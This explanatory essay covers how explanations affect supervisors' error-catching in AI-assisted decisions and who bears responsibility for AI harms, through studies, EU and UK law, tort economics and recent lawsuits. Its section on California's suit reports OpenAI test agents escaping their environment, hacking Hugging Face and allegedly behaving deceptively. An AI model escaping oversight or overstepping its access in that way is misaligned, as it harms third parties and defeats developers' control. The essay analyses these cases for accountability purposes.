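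Most explanations don't let a supervisor check an AI's answer without redoing the task. For example, an AI might highlight the phrases that led it to classify a film review as positive. Even if those phrases are full of praise, the reviewer may have hated the film, and the supervisor would have to read the rest of the review to find out. Highlighting is more useful when the highlighted text is enough to verify the answer, as when a sentence from a trusted encyclopedia states where Einstein was born.

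Fok and Weld give two reasons why explanations seldom help people catch errors by exposing bad reasoning. The AI's reasoning can look plausible even when its answer is wrong. The AI can also reach a correct answer through bad reasoning, and a person who spots the flaw may then reject that answer. Even if she avoids that mistake, she has to work out the answer herself and saves no time.

On this account, an explanation that an officer can check against the file will help her decide the case, even if the model reached its answer in a different way. Applicants and courts still need an explanation that is faithful to the model's computation.

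Fok and Weld sorted 29 earlier results, including one on lending, by whether the explanations let people verify the AI's answer. They judged that 24 did not. In 21 of those, the person and the AI together did not outperform the better of the two working alone. In the other three they did, but without needing the explanations. In all five cases where people could verify the answer, the pair outperformed either one alone. Such a clean split is suspect because Fok and Weld already knew the results when they judged which explanations allowed verification.

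One of the five successes now also looks weaker. Bowman and colleagues had participants question a language model in conversation. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data and concluded that some participants probably did well because they knew things the model did not. On factual questions, participants who had more than one exchange with the model were less likely to answer correctly.

The account becomes more useful with a cost attached. It is worth an officer's while to check a recommendation if

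*p* × *B* > *c*,

where *p* is her estimate of the chance that the recommendation is wrong, *B* is what catching an error is worth to her, and *c* is the cost of checking. This assumes that a check always reveals the error, which is generous.

Suppose a supervisor thinks one recommendation in ten is wrong and would spend 20 minutes to catch an error. Checking each recommendation is then worth up to two minutes of her time. Reassessing the application takes ten minutes, so she accepts the recommendation without checking. If the screen links the income figure to the payslips behind it, checking takes only half a minute, so she does it. But if the screen also shows a fluent paragraph of reasons that lowers her estimate of the risk of error from 10% to 2%, checking is worth only 24 seconds to her, and she skips it.

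An explanation can help supervisors catch errors by making decisions easier to check, or hinder them by making checking seem unnecessary, and a single explanation can do both. Several experiments since 2023 allow a fairer test of this idea than the studies that inspired it.

### Evidence without a verdict

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), most of them at Google DeepMind, came close to separating the two effects. They asked raters whether sentences written by the language model Gemini were factually accurate. An AI assistant split each sentence into claims, searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about them and gave a verdict. Over 1,918 sentences, the assistant alone was right 87.7% of the time and individual raters without it 75.1%. But on the 280 sentences where the assistant was least confident, it was right only 60.5% of the time, while a majority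 vote of unassisted raters was right 71.3% of the time. A lender using selective review would send its officers the comparable cases, those where its model is least confident.

The researchers then compared ten groups, averaging 72 people each, who saw different parts of the assistant's work or none of it. Only the display with search results and selected quotations, but no reasoning or verdict, significantly improved accuracy on the 280 sentences. When the assistant's hidden verdict was right, raters who saw this display were 79.3% accurate, compared with 71.3% for unassisted raters. When the verdict was wrong, they were 64.0% accurate, compared with 61.5% for unassisted raters, a difference that could be due to chance.

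Raters who also saw the reasoning and the verdict were 86% accurate when the assistant was right, but they did significantly worse than unassisted raters when it was wrong. Overall, they did not do significantly better than unassisted raters.

This fits well with the view that explanations help when they reduce the effort of checking. A quotation from a web page saves the rater a search. Search results without selected quotations did not help, probably because reading through them takes about as long as searching. When the researchers added the verdict, the quotations stayed on the screen and checking was as easy as before, but raters had less reason to do it. A quotation can also be sound even when the assistant draws the wrong conclusion from it, which may be why the evidence alone did no harm.

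The benefit of the quotations disappeared with practice. In a later round with the same pool of raters, unassisted accuracy on the full set rose from 75.1% to 82.7%, and quotations no longer made a significant difference. Raters who saw the full display, including the verdict and its confidence, now did significantly worse than unassisted raters. Quotations presumably save little time for raters who have become quick at searching.

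Practice may also explain part of the gain in the study's main result. When the AI decided the cases it was confident about and raters with quotations decided the rest, accuracy was 91.3%, compared with 89.3% when the raters had no help. But the researchers collected the assisted ratings later, from a pool that included people who had already done the task.

### Two answers instead of one

In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) looked for similar gains on a wider range of problems, including science questions, long documents and conversations in which an AI assistant might be deceiving its user. The model GPT-5-mini answered 68.9% of the test questions correctly, compared with 49.9% for a majority vote of lay raters. When the model had low confidence in its answer, other raters saw its two most likely answers, each with a short explanation.

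On 122 such questions, the raters' accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, slightly above the 37.7% that the model achieved alone. Accuracy rose by 17.4 percentage points where the model's answer was right and by 5.3 points where it was wrong, though the smaller gain could be due to chance. Xu and colleagues interpret this as overreliance, which seems too strong because people did no worse with the suggestions than without them when the model was wrong. The study had only 46 people in this condition. None of them saw the two answers without explanations, so the study cannot show what the explanations contributed.

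The researchers' reading of individual cases more directly supports the idea that the usefulness of suggestions depends on how much work checking takes. Suggestions helped most when they reduced that work, for example by giving the rater one specific idea to test against a long text. On tedious tasks, people used the suggestions to avoid checking. They also tended to fix on the first answer and discount the second, even when the second was right.

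In another condition, the model broke each question into smaller ones, and people helped with the uncertain ones. This raised accuracy by 25 points on questions about long documents but did not improve detection of deception. The smaller questions covered the topic of the conversation, such as gardening advice, but not whether the assistant was behaving suspiciously. The lender could make the same mistake with a screen that lets officers check income and debts in seconds but never prompts them to check whether the credit record belongs to the applicant.

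Recchia and colleagues tried giving people arguments for both sides of a question. Their 192 participants each answered four two-choice questions, on medicine, contract law, the law of evidence and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. They answered once alone and again after talking to a 2023 OpenAI language model. The researchers told participants that the model was right most of the time, and chose the questions so that its own answer was right on three of the four. Half the participants first read arguments that a model had written for each answer.

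After the conversation, participants were right 71% of the time, less than the 75% they would have scored by always accepting the model's answer. The arguments did not significantly improve overall accuracy, but people who read them did better on the questions that the model got wrong. These people shifted less towards the model's answer in general, and there was no significant evidence that the arguments helped them judge when to shift. Reading both sides seems to have made the model less persuasive without making its answers easier to check. An officer who read such arguments might catch more errors but also overrule more correct answers.

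Some participants did find a way to check the model's answer. Of the 72 conversations in which a participant ended up with the right answer despite the model's wrong one, 40 involved participants who got the model to contradict itself, pieced together what it told them, or did both. A contradiction is a useful warning sign because a person can notice one without knowing contract law. In another 20 of the 72, the model gave the right answer this time.

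Doing their own research does not always help people catch a model's errors. In a second experiment by Recchia and colleagues, people read long answers from a language model and then researched the questions online. They became more confident in the model's answers, including the wrong ones.

### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

A supervisor might resist persuasion better if she forms her own view first. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, using an AI that gradually failed. Their 48 participants, whom they call physicians although 18 were final-year medical students, each classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. The researchers told participants that the AI was 96% accurate, but it got 90% of the first ten recordings right, 60% of the second ten,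 50% of the third and none of the last. For the last ten, the sound and the picture on the screen came from different recordings, as an extra clue that something was wrong.

Half the participants saw the AI's answer before they heard the recording. The others listened, gave their own answer, saw the AI's and could then change their minds. Final accuracy across both groups fell from 81% on the first ten recordings to 58% on the last ten. On the last ten, people who answered first scored 52%, and people who saw the AI's answer first scored 65%. With 24 people in each group and widely varying scores, the gap between the groups could be due to chance, but there was no sign that answering first protected people's accuracy.

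People's initial answers did not become significantly less accurate over the session, but after seeing the AI's answers, they abandoned right answers for wrong ones. Only six of the 48 people later said unprompted that the AI had become less reliable, and only 18 said so when the researchers asked directly about changes.

The experiment did not vary explanations, but the account based on the effort of checking helps explain its results. Making people decide before seeing the AI's answer forces them to do the work of checking, but it gives them no way to settle a disagreement. Suppose a physician is right about 80% of recordings and believes that the AI is right about 96%. If their errors are independent, she should expect the AI to be right in six out of seven disagreements, because 0.96 × 0.20 is six times 0.04 × 0.80. Deferring was therefore reasonable at first, but as disagreements mounted,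 participants lost confidence in themselves sooner than they lost trust in the AI.

A study of skin disease in *Nature Medicine*, by contrast, suggests that it helps to decide before seeing the AI's suggestion. Digital Health Insights, a trade publication, describes how primary care physicians and lay people judged images of skin lesions with an AI prediction alone, a prediction with an explanation written by a language model, or example images of similar conditions. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, which appears to describe the same experiment, reports that even physicians deferred more when they saw the AI's suggestion before forming their own view, especially when a language model's explanation came first. According to HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis*, the findings suggest that designers could reduce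 overreliance by having users commit to a hypothesis first.

The skin and heart studies are compatible if deciding before seeing the AI's answer keeps people from anchoring on it, but doesn't stop them from deferring to the AI when they strongly believe it is more accurate than they are. A hospital that adopts this practice would also have to tell its physicians when the AI's accuracy falls.

The skin study also shows why the same explanation can have opposite effects on different people. Physicians generally used the explanations to check their own reasoning. Lay people were more likely to adopt the explanations as their own view, because a person can verify an answer only if she knows what a right one looks like.

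Professional knowledge does not guarantee that supervisors will catch errors, even when they see explanations. *From model failure to system harm*, a paper on healthcare safety, cites a randomised study of 457 clinicians in which a systematically biased AI lowered diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports that accuracy fell to 61.7% without explanations and was 63.9% with them, a difference that was not statistically significant. The explanations were images. An image showing what a model relied on can reveal an obvious fault, such as a diagnosis of lung cancer based on a mark outside the lung, but it does not confirm that a diagnosis is correct.

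### Discrimination in plain view

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran the experiment closest to the lender's situation (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*). It first recruited 528 people in Italy and Germany as "applicants", who added up numbers for five minutes, as a stand-in for work, and played a game in which they received a loan and chose how much to repay. The researchers used the results to train "generic" models, which took gender and nationality into account, and "fair" models, which did not.

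Then 1,411 human resources and banking professionals each looked at 12 pairs of applicants and chose whom to hire or lend to. About a third worked alone, a third saw recommendations from a fair model and a third saw them from a generic model. Their pay depended on how well an applicant they had chosen performed. Everyone who saw recommendations also saw the model's grade for each characteristic, such as two plus signs for "male" and two minus signs for "female". The researchers warned users of the generic models that relying on them might lead to discrimination.

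The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair models than the generic ones. Those working alone had favoured women. With a fair model this preference disappeared, and with a generic model it turned into discrimination against women. The generic models also led to discrimination against Italians. The professionals' own preferences influenced their choices just as much with a model as without one.

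However, even when a model graded one applicant two steps above the other, participants chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, although most would have earned more by always following the model. Gaudeul and colleagues call this algorithm aversion. Even so, this weak influence on each decision was enough to reverse the direction of discrimination across the group.

The cost account does not easily explain this result if *c* is all that matters. Participants could check whether a model penalised women by glancing at the minus signs, and the researchers had already told them what to expect. *B*, the value of catching the error, was missing. Participants earned money for choosing applicants who performed well and nothing for rejecting discriminatory advice. In follow-up interviews and workshops, they put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness when the two conflicted,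 and they asked for better guidance on when to override. An explanation can show an officer that a recommendation is discriminatory, but she also needs to know that the lender wants her to reject it.

The experiment cannot show whether the grades made the discrimination better or worse, because nobody received a model's recommendation without them.

### From the laboratory to the credit desk

Few participants in this research resemble a credit officer. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments that measured whether people followed AI advice when they should. Twenty used lay people or online crowd workers, and seven used a simulated AI. Nagendran, Festor and Faisal (2024) report that few clinical studies of explanations have observed physicians in realistic settings. A trained credit officer can verify things that a lay participant cannot, so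 these experiments may understate how much a good explanation would help her.

The usual experimental procedure may also make people look more independent of the AI than they would be at work. In 20 of the 22 experiments, participants made their own decision before they saw the AI's advice, so that researchers could measure how the advice changed it. Cognitive forcing uses this same step to reduce overreliance. By contrast, an officer who opens a file and finds "refuse" at the top has not yet made a decision to defend. Raees and Papangelis list cognitive forcing among the measures that improved reliance, and explanations based on features or examples among those that had no effect, but each entry is based on only a few studies.

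Errors are also far more common in the laboratory. Recchia's participants worked with a model that was wrong on a quarter of the questions, and Schlicker's with an AI that was wrong half the time over the whole session. The lender's system is wrong only one time in ten, so an officer has less reason to look for errors. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a mammogram experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which radiologists saw ten correct suggestions in a row before any wrong ones. This imitates, on a small scale, the months that a real system might work well before it fails.

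Laboratory experiments can hardly reproduce the stakes of real decisions. Recchia and colleagues told half their participants about a possible £6 bonus for good questioning, and it made no significant difference. That is weak evidence about an officer who could lose her job or who has just spoken to the applicant. Real consequences should give supervisors more reason to catch errors, but a real workload leaves them less time to check, and we cannot tell from these experiments which effect is larger.

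A study session of an hour or two cannot show what a supervisor learns over a year. Fok and Weld accept that faithful explanations may gradually teach people what an AI is good and bad at, even if they do not help with the case at hand. An officer might learn from a hundred explanations that the system often overlooks second incomes and start looking for them, or she might equally stop reading the explanations after the first week.

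Asking officers whether they find the explanations useful will not establish whether the explanations help them catch errors. Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025) cite a study that found no correlation between how useful clinicians said explanations were and how much the explanations influenced them. The lender would learn more by planting known errors among the day's recommendations. It could give half the officers links to the documents behind each figure and the other half a list of how much each figure contributed to the score. It could then count how many errors each group caught and, separately, how many correct recommendations each group overrode.

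## Who answers for an AI decision

Some wrong decisions will get past the lender's officers, however well it equips them. Suppose an officer misses a second payslip and confirms the refusal of a loan that should have been approved. The software firm's engineers never saw the file, the head of credit didn't know it existed, and the officer had 2.4 minutes to read it. Each of them can truthfully say they had little chance to prevent the mistake.

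### The responsibility gap

Andreas Matthias named this problem in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004). With an ordinary machine, he argued, the manufacturer answers for bad design and the operator for bad use, because both can predict its behaviour. A machine that keeps learning in use changes its own rules, until neither of them can predict what it will do. Matthias thought it unjust to blame people for behaviour they could neither foresee nor control. Society would therefore have to give up such machines or accept harms that nobody answers for.

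Robert Sparrow applied the argument to war in *Killer Robots* (2007). He imagined an autonomous weapon that commits a war crime and asked who could justly be blamed. The programmer may have warned the army that the weapon would sometimes pick the wrong target. The commander sent it into battle but did not choose its targets. The weapon cannot suffer, so punishing it would be meaningless. Sparrow held that a just war requires someone who can answer for the deaths, and concluded that armies should not use such weapons.

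One reply is that real gaps are rare, because blame does not require such detailed foresight. A man who lets a vicious dog run loose is to blame when it bites, even though he could not have predicted whom it would bite. Likewise, the software firm cannot say which of tomorrow's recommendations will be wrong, but it knows that about 100 will be. Daniel Tigard argues more generally in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021) that our ways of holding one another responsible are flexible enough to cope with new technology.

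That seems right about many harms, but it leaves some out. If officers working alone used to get 15% of decisions wrong, the lender did nothing wrong by adopting a system that gets 10% wrong. If the software firm and the officers were also reasonably careful, nobody is at fault when an applicant is wrongly refused. This happens without AI too, since careful surgeons also lose patients. But somebody may still have to compensate the applicant, so it helps to separate who pays from who is to blame.

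Other gaps have more ordinary causes. According to Lechterman, accountability requires agreement on who must answer to whom, for what and by which standards. It also requires that whoever must answer is able to. He cites research that found the World Bank remarkably accountable to the governments that authorise it but remarkably unaccountable to the people its decisions affect. Similarly, a lender could report to its regulator every quarter but never answer an applicant's letters. The lender could close that gap by making someone responsible for replying.

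A second reply to Matthias and Sparrow is that people can close the gap by accepting responsibility in advance. In *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare* (2015), Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens suggest that a person of high enough standing could agree beforehand to answer for whatever an autonomous weapon does. This works well for compensation, since insurers already pay for accidents they did not cause. But it works less well for blame, because promising to take the blame doesn't make someone guilty, and an organisation could pay a junior employee to make that promise.

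John Danaher's *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (2022) goes further and argues that we should sometimes welcome a responsibility gap. When a hospital has too few ventilators, any choice wrongs somebody, and the doctor who makes it carries a heavy burden. Delegating the choice to a machine could relieve her of some of that burden. Few loan refusals are tragic in this sense, so the argument does little to excuse the lender. Even in the hospital, a family might reasonably want to hear from a person why their father did not get a ventilator.

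Lawmakers have mostly followed the second reply. They assign duties before anything goes wrong, so a court or regulator can ask who breached one without first deciding who controlled the machine.

### Duties by role

The EU's AI Act assigns duties to the provider and the deployer of an AI system. Article 16 covers the provider, which in the lender's case is the software firm. Before selling a high-risk system, the firm must make sure the system meets the Act's technical requirements, including those on human oversight and logging. It must also run a quality management system, put the product through a conformity assessment and register it. If the product later turns out not to comply, the firm must correct or withdraw it.

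Article 26 covers the deployer, in this case the lender. The lender must use the system according to the instructions, assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the necessary support. The duty to support them is probably a better basis than Article 14 for arguing that 2.4 minutes a file is too short. Where the lender controls the input data, it must make sure they are relevant and sufficiently representative. It must suspend use of the system if it has reason to think that following the instructions creates a risk, and it must tell applicants that it uses such a system in decisions about them.

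A deployer can take on the provider's duties without writing any software. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25* page, this happens when a company rebrands a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk. Suppose the lender tells the officers to paste applications into a general-purpose chatbot and ask it for a risk score. Credit scoring is a high-risk purpose, so the lender is now responsible for the chatbot's conformity assessment and technical documentation.

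Data Protection Report, a legal blog, notes that a company can also become a provider by creating an AI agent for a high-risk purpose, such as sifting CVs. It advises deployers to use internal policies and, ideally, technical controls to avoid becoming providers by accident. The European Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 state that human involvement does not affect whether a system is high-risk.

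When a deployer becomes the provider, the original provider no longer has that role for the system. It must still supply information and reasonable technical access, unless it had clearly ruled out turning its product into a high-risk system. If a chatbot company's terms of use exclude credit scoring, a lender that uses the chatbot for it anyway could therefore have a provider's duties without the means to fulfill them. That may be harsh, but it gives lenders a good reason not to use the chatbot this way.

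The Act's main weakness here is that it does little for the person harmed. An authority can fine a provider or deployer that breaks these duties up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, but the Act does not entitle the applicant to compensation. Both companies may also have complied, since a refusal can be wrong even when the firm has passed its assessment and the lender has assigned a trained officer.

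### Named people inside the organisation

A company can meet its duties only through its staff, and if several departments share a duty, each may assume that another is handling it. Some rules therefore require companies to name the people in charge.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI does this for developers of the most capable models, those that could cause harm on a large scale. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) interprets the code's Commitment 8, which requires a developer to allocate four responsibilities:

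- Risk oversight is supervision of how the company assesses and reduces risks, for example by a committee of the board.
- Risk ownership is the management of the risks themselves, for example by the head of research.
- Risk support and monitoring helps and checks the risk owners. A chief risk officer might do this, but not an executive who also runs product development.
- Risk assurance tells the board whether the whole arrangement works, usually through internal or external auditors.

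The separation matters because a head of research who wants to release a model is a poor judge of whether it is too dangerous to release. The developer must describe the allocation of responsibilities in its safety and security framework, give the people who hold them enough staff, money, information and computing power, and promote a healthy risk culture. The European Commission report concentrates on the four roles because they most need clarifying.

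Developers take on these commitments by signing the code, which is voluntary. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that developers may show compliance with the AI Act in other ways. The code would not cover the lender's software firm, because the firm's scoring model does one narrow job, but it might cover the developer of a language model that the firm uses to read payslips. The code also gives outsiders who are harmed no claim against the head of research or anyone else.

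The UK's financial regulators can punish individuals. A parliamentary commission reported in 2013 that top bankers had avoided accountability for the financial crisis by claiming ignorance or hiding behind collective decisions. In response, the UK imposed personal duties on senior managers in banks in 2016, and extended the regime to most other financial firms, including consumer lenders, in 2019. The regulator approves each senior manager, and a written statement sets out her responsibilities. To penalise her for the firm's failure, the regulator must prove that the firm broke a rule, that she was responsible at the time for the part of the business where the breach occurred, and that she did not take reasonable steps to prevent it.

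This deals with the knowledge condition, because a manager who doesn't know how the scoring model performs has no excuse if finding out was part of her job. She also can't simply rely on the supplier. In 2018 TSB, a British bank, moved its customers to a new IT platform, and many could not use their accounts properly for weeks. Regulators fined the bank £48.65 million. In 2023 they fined its former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 for failing to take reasonable steps to make sure the bank managed its IT supplier adequately.

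However, the standard of reasonable steps protects a manager who did her job. A head of credit who tested the model, read the audits and acted on complaints is not liable for the wrong refusals that remain. This is fair to her, but it doesn't help the applicants who were wrongly refused. Cases against managers are also slow and rare, and a firm can make them harder to prove by splitting responsibility for a model's risks among the heads of lending, technology and risk.

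### Liability for defective products

The EU's new Product Liability Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. An injured person must prove that the product was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused it. She does not have to prove that anybody was careless, so the manufacturer may have to pay even when nobody is to blame. The directive covers products that companies put on the market or into service after 9 December 2026, and EU countries have until that day to write it into national law.

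A patient injured because an AI system proposed the wrong dose of insulin would struggle to show where in the software the fault lay, so the directive lets a court order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. If the manufacturer refuses, the court must presume a defect. The court must also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove and the patient shows that it is likely. The manufacturer can try to rebut either presumption.

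The directive also covers products that change after sale. When deciding whether a product is defective, a court must consider the effect of the product's ability to keep learning. Manufacturers remain liable for defects caused by updates under their control. A company that substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control becomes liable as a manufacturer.

One defence partly reopens the gap that Matthias described. A manufacturer can escape liability by proving that scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect while the product was under its control. A developer might therefore argue that nobody could have predicted what its model learned. This argument should usually fail, because a tester can discover that a model is unreliable without predicting each mistake. Courts have not yet decided the question, and individual countries may exclude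 the defence.

The directive would barely help the lender's applicants. It covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and the loss of data not used for professional purposes. According to the preamble, purely economic loss, such as the extra interest paid by a woman who had to borrow elsewhere at a higher rate, does not trigger liability by itself, and neither do discrimination or breaches of privacy.

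She would have to rely on other law. If the data company confused her with a namesake, it may have broken the GDPR's rule that personal data must be accurate, and the GDPR entitles people to compensation for damage caused by violations. If the model penalised her for being a woman, she could use discrimination law. Otherwise she may have to prove negligence under national rules. The Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 to make such claims easier to prove, but withdrew it in 2025.

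### Contracts that shift losses

The lender and the software firm can decide between themselves who finally pays. The firm might guarantee a maximum error rate for the model, or agree to reimburse the lender for claims caused by a defect. It will probably also want to cap its liability. If the lender pays €200,000 a year for the software and the cap is one year's fees, a fault that costs the lender €2 million leaves it with a loss of €1.8 million.

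A contract binds only the companies that signed it. The applicant can still sue the lender, and under the Product Liability Directive a manufacturer cannot use a contract to limit its liability to an injured person. The AI Act gives companies only limited room to agree on who holds the provider's duties. Under Article 25, as reproduced on activeMind.legal's *Article 25* page, a company that puts its own name on a high-risk system becomes the provider "without prejudice to contractual arrangements" that allocate the obligations differently. The rule for companies that substantially modify a system has no such exception.

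Contracts also fail when one side has much more bargaining power or cannot pay. A small lender may have to accept whatever cap on liability a large AI company offers. A start-up may promise to cover every loss and go bankrupt after the first serious one, so a careful lender would ask to see its insurance.

### Who can prevent the harm most cheaply

None of these instruments settles who ought to bear a loss. In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi proposed an influential economic answer, which is to place liability on whoever can avoid the harm most cheaply. If party *i* can prevent a harm at cost *C*(*i*), the rule chooses the party with the lowest *C*(*i*). Prevention is worthwhile if

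*C*(*i*) < *P* × *H*,

where *P* is the probability of the harm without prevention and *H* is its size. A party that must pay for the harm has a reason to spend up to *P* × *H* on preventing it. If liability falls on somebody whose costs are higher than that, she will save money by paying for the harm and letting it continue.

The economist Ronald Coase pointed out in 1960 that if bargaining cost nothing, the parties would arrange for the cheapest prevention no matter whom the law held liable. The lender and the software firm can bargain to some extent, but applicants can't because they don't know who the software firm is.

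#### Bad training data

Suppose the firm trained its model on data with too few self-employed people, so the model overestimates their risk. Each lender then wrongly refuses three applicants a day, or 750 over 250 working days. If each wrong refusal costs the applicant and the lender a combined €200, the yearly loss is €150,000 per lender, or €6 million across the firm's 40 customers. The firm could collect better data for €100,000, while a lender could find and correct the problem only through a statistical audit costing €200,000 a year.

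The firm should be liable for the loss unless the lender supplied the training data from its own records and knew what was missing. A liable firm would fix the data, whereas each lender would find it cheaper to pay €150,000 than to commission the audit, and the errors would continue.

#### Misuse

Now suppose the instructions restrict the model to personal loans, but the lender uses it for business loans. The lender should be liable because it can avoid the harm by following the instructions, while the firm would have to monitor all 40 customers.

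The answer could change if the firm knows that customers often use the software for business loans, and if it could block that use with a €5,000 change. Similarly, the AI Act requires deployers to follow the instructions but also requires providers to plan for reasonably foreseeable misuse.

#### A missed override

An officer can't know which files need more care, though she seems the obvious person to blame if she confirms a refusal without noticing the second payslip, since she could have prevented it by reading more carefully. Spending four minutes instead of 2.4 on each of the 1,000 daily applications would take officers almost 27 more hours a day, or €800 at €30 an hour. If the lender had software flag the 50 files with more than one payslip and gave officers four minutes for only those, the extra time would cost €40 a day.

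If the missed payslips cause one wrong refusal a day, at a loss of €200, the flag is worth having and the slower review is not. Only the lender or the software firm can add the flag, so one of them should bear the loss. Blaming the officer would make her a moral crumple zone, someone who takes the blame for a failure she had little power to prevent. Blaming her would be fair if she had the time and the flag but never opened the file. Even then, the law usually makes employers pay for their employees' negligence at work, and the lender can discipline her afterwards.

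The rule is limited because courts rarely know what prevention would have cost each party, and because several parties sometimes need to take care at once. It can also be unfair. The woman whom the data company confused with her namesake may be able to prevent further harm at the lowest cost once she has a letter naming the missed payments, and it is reasonable to expect her to dispute the record. But it would be wrong to make her pay for the original refusal, because she did not choose the system or gain anything from it.

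### A jury divides the fault

A court may divide the fault between a supervisor and a manufacturer when both could have prevented a harm. A Miami jury did this in August 2025 in Benavides v. Tesla, a case about a driver using Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system. Autopilot could steer and control the car's speed, but the driver was its supervisor because he had to pay attention and take over when necessary.

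In April 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV and the two people standing beside it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and injuring Dillon Angulo (*Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash*, Claims Journal, 2026).

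Tesla argued that McGee had caused the crash. His foot was on the accelerator, which overrode Autopilot's speed control. The plaintiffs argued that Tesla had let drivers use Autopilot on roads it was not designed for and had encouraged them to trust it too much. The jury found Tesla 33% responsible and McGee 67%.

By Calabresi's rule, a court that had to choose one party might well have chosen McGee, because he only had to look at the road. But Tesla could have prevented many similar crashes by restricting where Autopilot worked, and it had good reason to expect that some drivers would stop paying attention. Dividing the fault gives both a reason to take more care.

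The division also decides how much the victims can recover from each party. The jury put the compensatory damages at about $129 million, of which Tesla's 33% came to $42.6 million, and ordered Tesla to pay another $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish and deter. Under the EU's new Product Liability Directive, a manufacturer's liability to the victim is not reduced when a third party also contributed to the harm. The victims could therefore claim all their compensation from the manufacturer, which could then try to recover a share from the driver.

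Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, finding that the evidence "more than supported" it, and Tesla appealed. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the appeal court in July to throw out the judgment or at least cap the punitive damages at three times the compensatory damages. The cap would reduce the punitive damages from $200 million to about $128 million if the court counts only Tesla's share of the compensatory damages.

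The U.S. Chamber of Commerce and its allies also filed a brief supporting Tesla on 9 July, objecting to a duty to adopt non-standard features in cars, according to the Chamber's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026) page, which lists the appeal as pending. If they win on that point, manufacturers elsewhere could more easily argue that a warning to pay attention is enough. But even if the verdict stands, another jury could divide the fault differently, because one jury's percentages set no precedent for other crashes.

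### California's suit against OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their test environment and hacked into another AI company, Hugging Face. Nobody was supervising each step. California sued OpenAI on 16 November, and its case depends largely on whether a developer can be held responsible for actions it did not order.

The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* argues that the attack was "entirely foreseeable". It alleges that OpenAI knew its models could behave destructively and deceptively, removed safeguards while testing them, and used a flawed environment without proper oversight. In the weeks before the attack, according to the complaint, OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had already escaped.

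California's argument is a legal version of the dog-owner reply to Matthias. The state claims that OpenAI knew enough about the risk to be responsible for what followed, without claiming that it could have predicted an attack on Hugging Face in particular. Attorney General Rob Bonta said at a press conference, "I reject the notion that we can pass off the blame to machines" (Wells, 2026, *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public*).

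California relies on two laws in its complaint against OpenAI. One prohibits unfair and deceptive business practices, and the state says OpenAI's assurances about safety were misleading. The other covers public nuisance, which is conduct that endangers the community at large. When California used nuisance law against makers of lead paint, the courts required proof that the companies had promoted the paint for home use while knowing it was dangerous. That may be why the complaint heavily emphasizes what OpenAI knew.

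*California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that the state wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a challenge that every major AI lab has identified, and that it has strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports since the incident. The first part of that reply could backfire, because if every lab knew about the problem, it is harder for any of them to call it unforeseeable.

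The complaint names two OpenAI companies and leaves room for up to 100 further defendants, but so far names no individual. Florida, by contrast, sued both OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in June over the risks of ChatGPT, as the Associated Press' *Florida sues OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman* (2026) reported. A case against a company is usually easier to prove because the state need not show what each executive knew. But it may have less effect on the executives, who do not pay the company's penalties themselves.

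No court has yet ruled on California's claims. The remedies the state seeks mostly target OpenAI's future conduct and profits, so even if the state wins them all, Hugging Face would probably have to bring its own claim to recover its losses.

### Could the machine answer for itself?

When it is hard to find the person responsible for an AI decision, the law could treat the machine as a legal person. In February 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider, among other options, eventually creating a special legal status for robots. The most sophisticated autonomous robots would become "electronic persons" responsible for compensating for any damage they caused. The resolution did not propose giving them the rights of human beings.

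The idea has legal precedents. A company is a legal person that can own property, sign contracts and lose a lawsuit, even though it has no feelings. Maritime law lets a creditor bring a claim against a ship itself and have it sold to pay the debt. If a robot were an electronic person, its makers and users could pay into a fund or buy insurance in its name. A victim could then claim against the robot without having to find out which supplier made the mistake.

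Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein have since made a different argument in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), that AI systems with legal rights would be safer. They propose letting advanced systems own property and make contracts, so that the systems have more to gain from cooperating with people than from fighting them. A system that owned property could also lose it in court. But this depends on systems having lasting goals of their own and responding to incentives much as people do, so it is of little use for a credit-scoring model.

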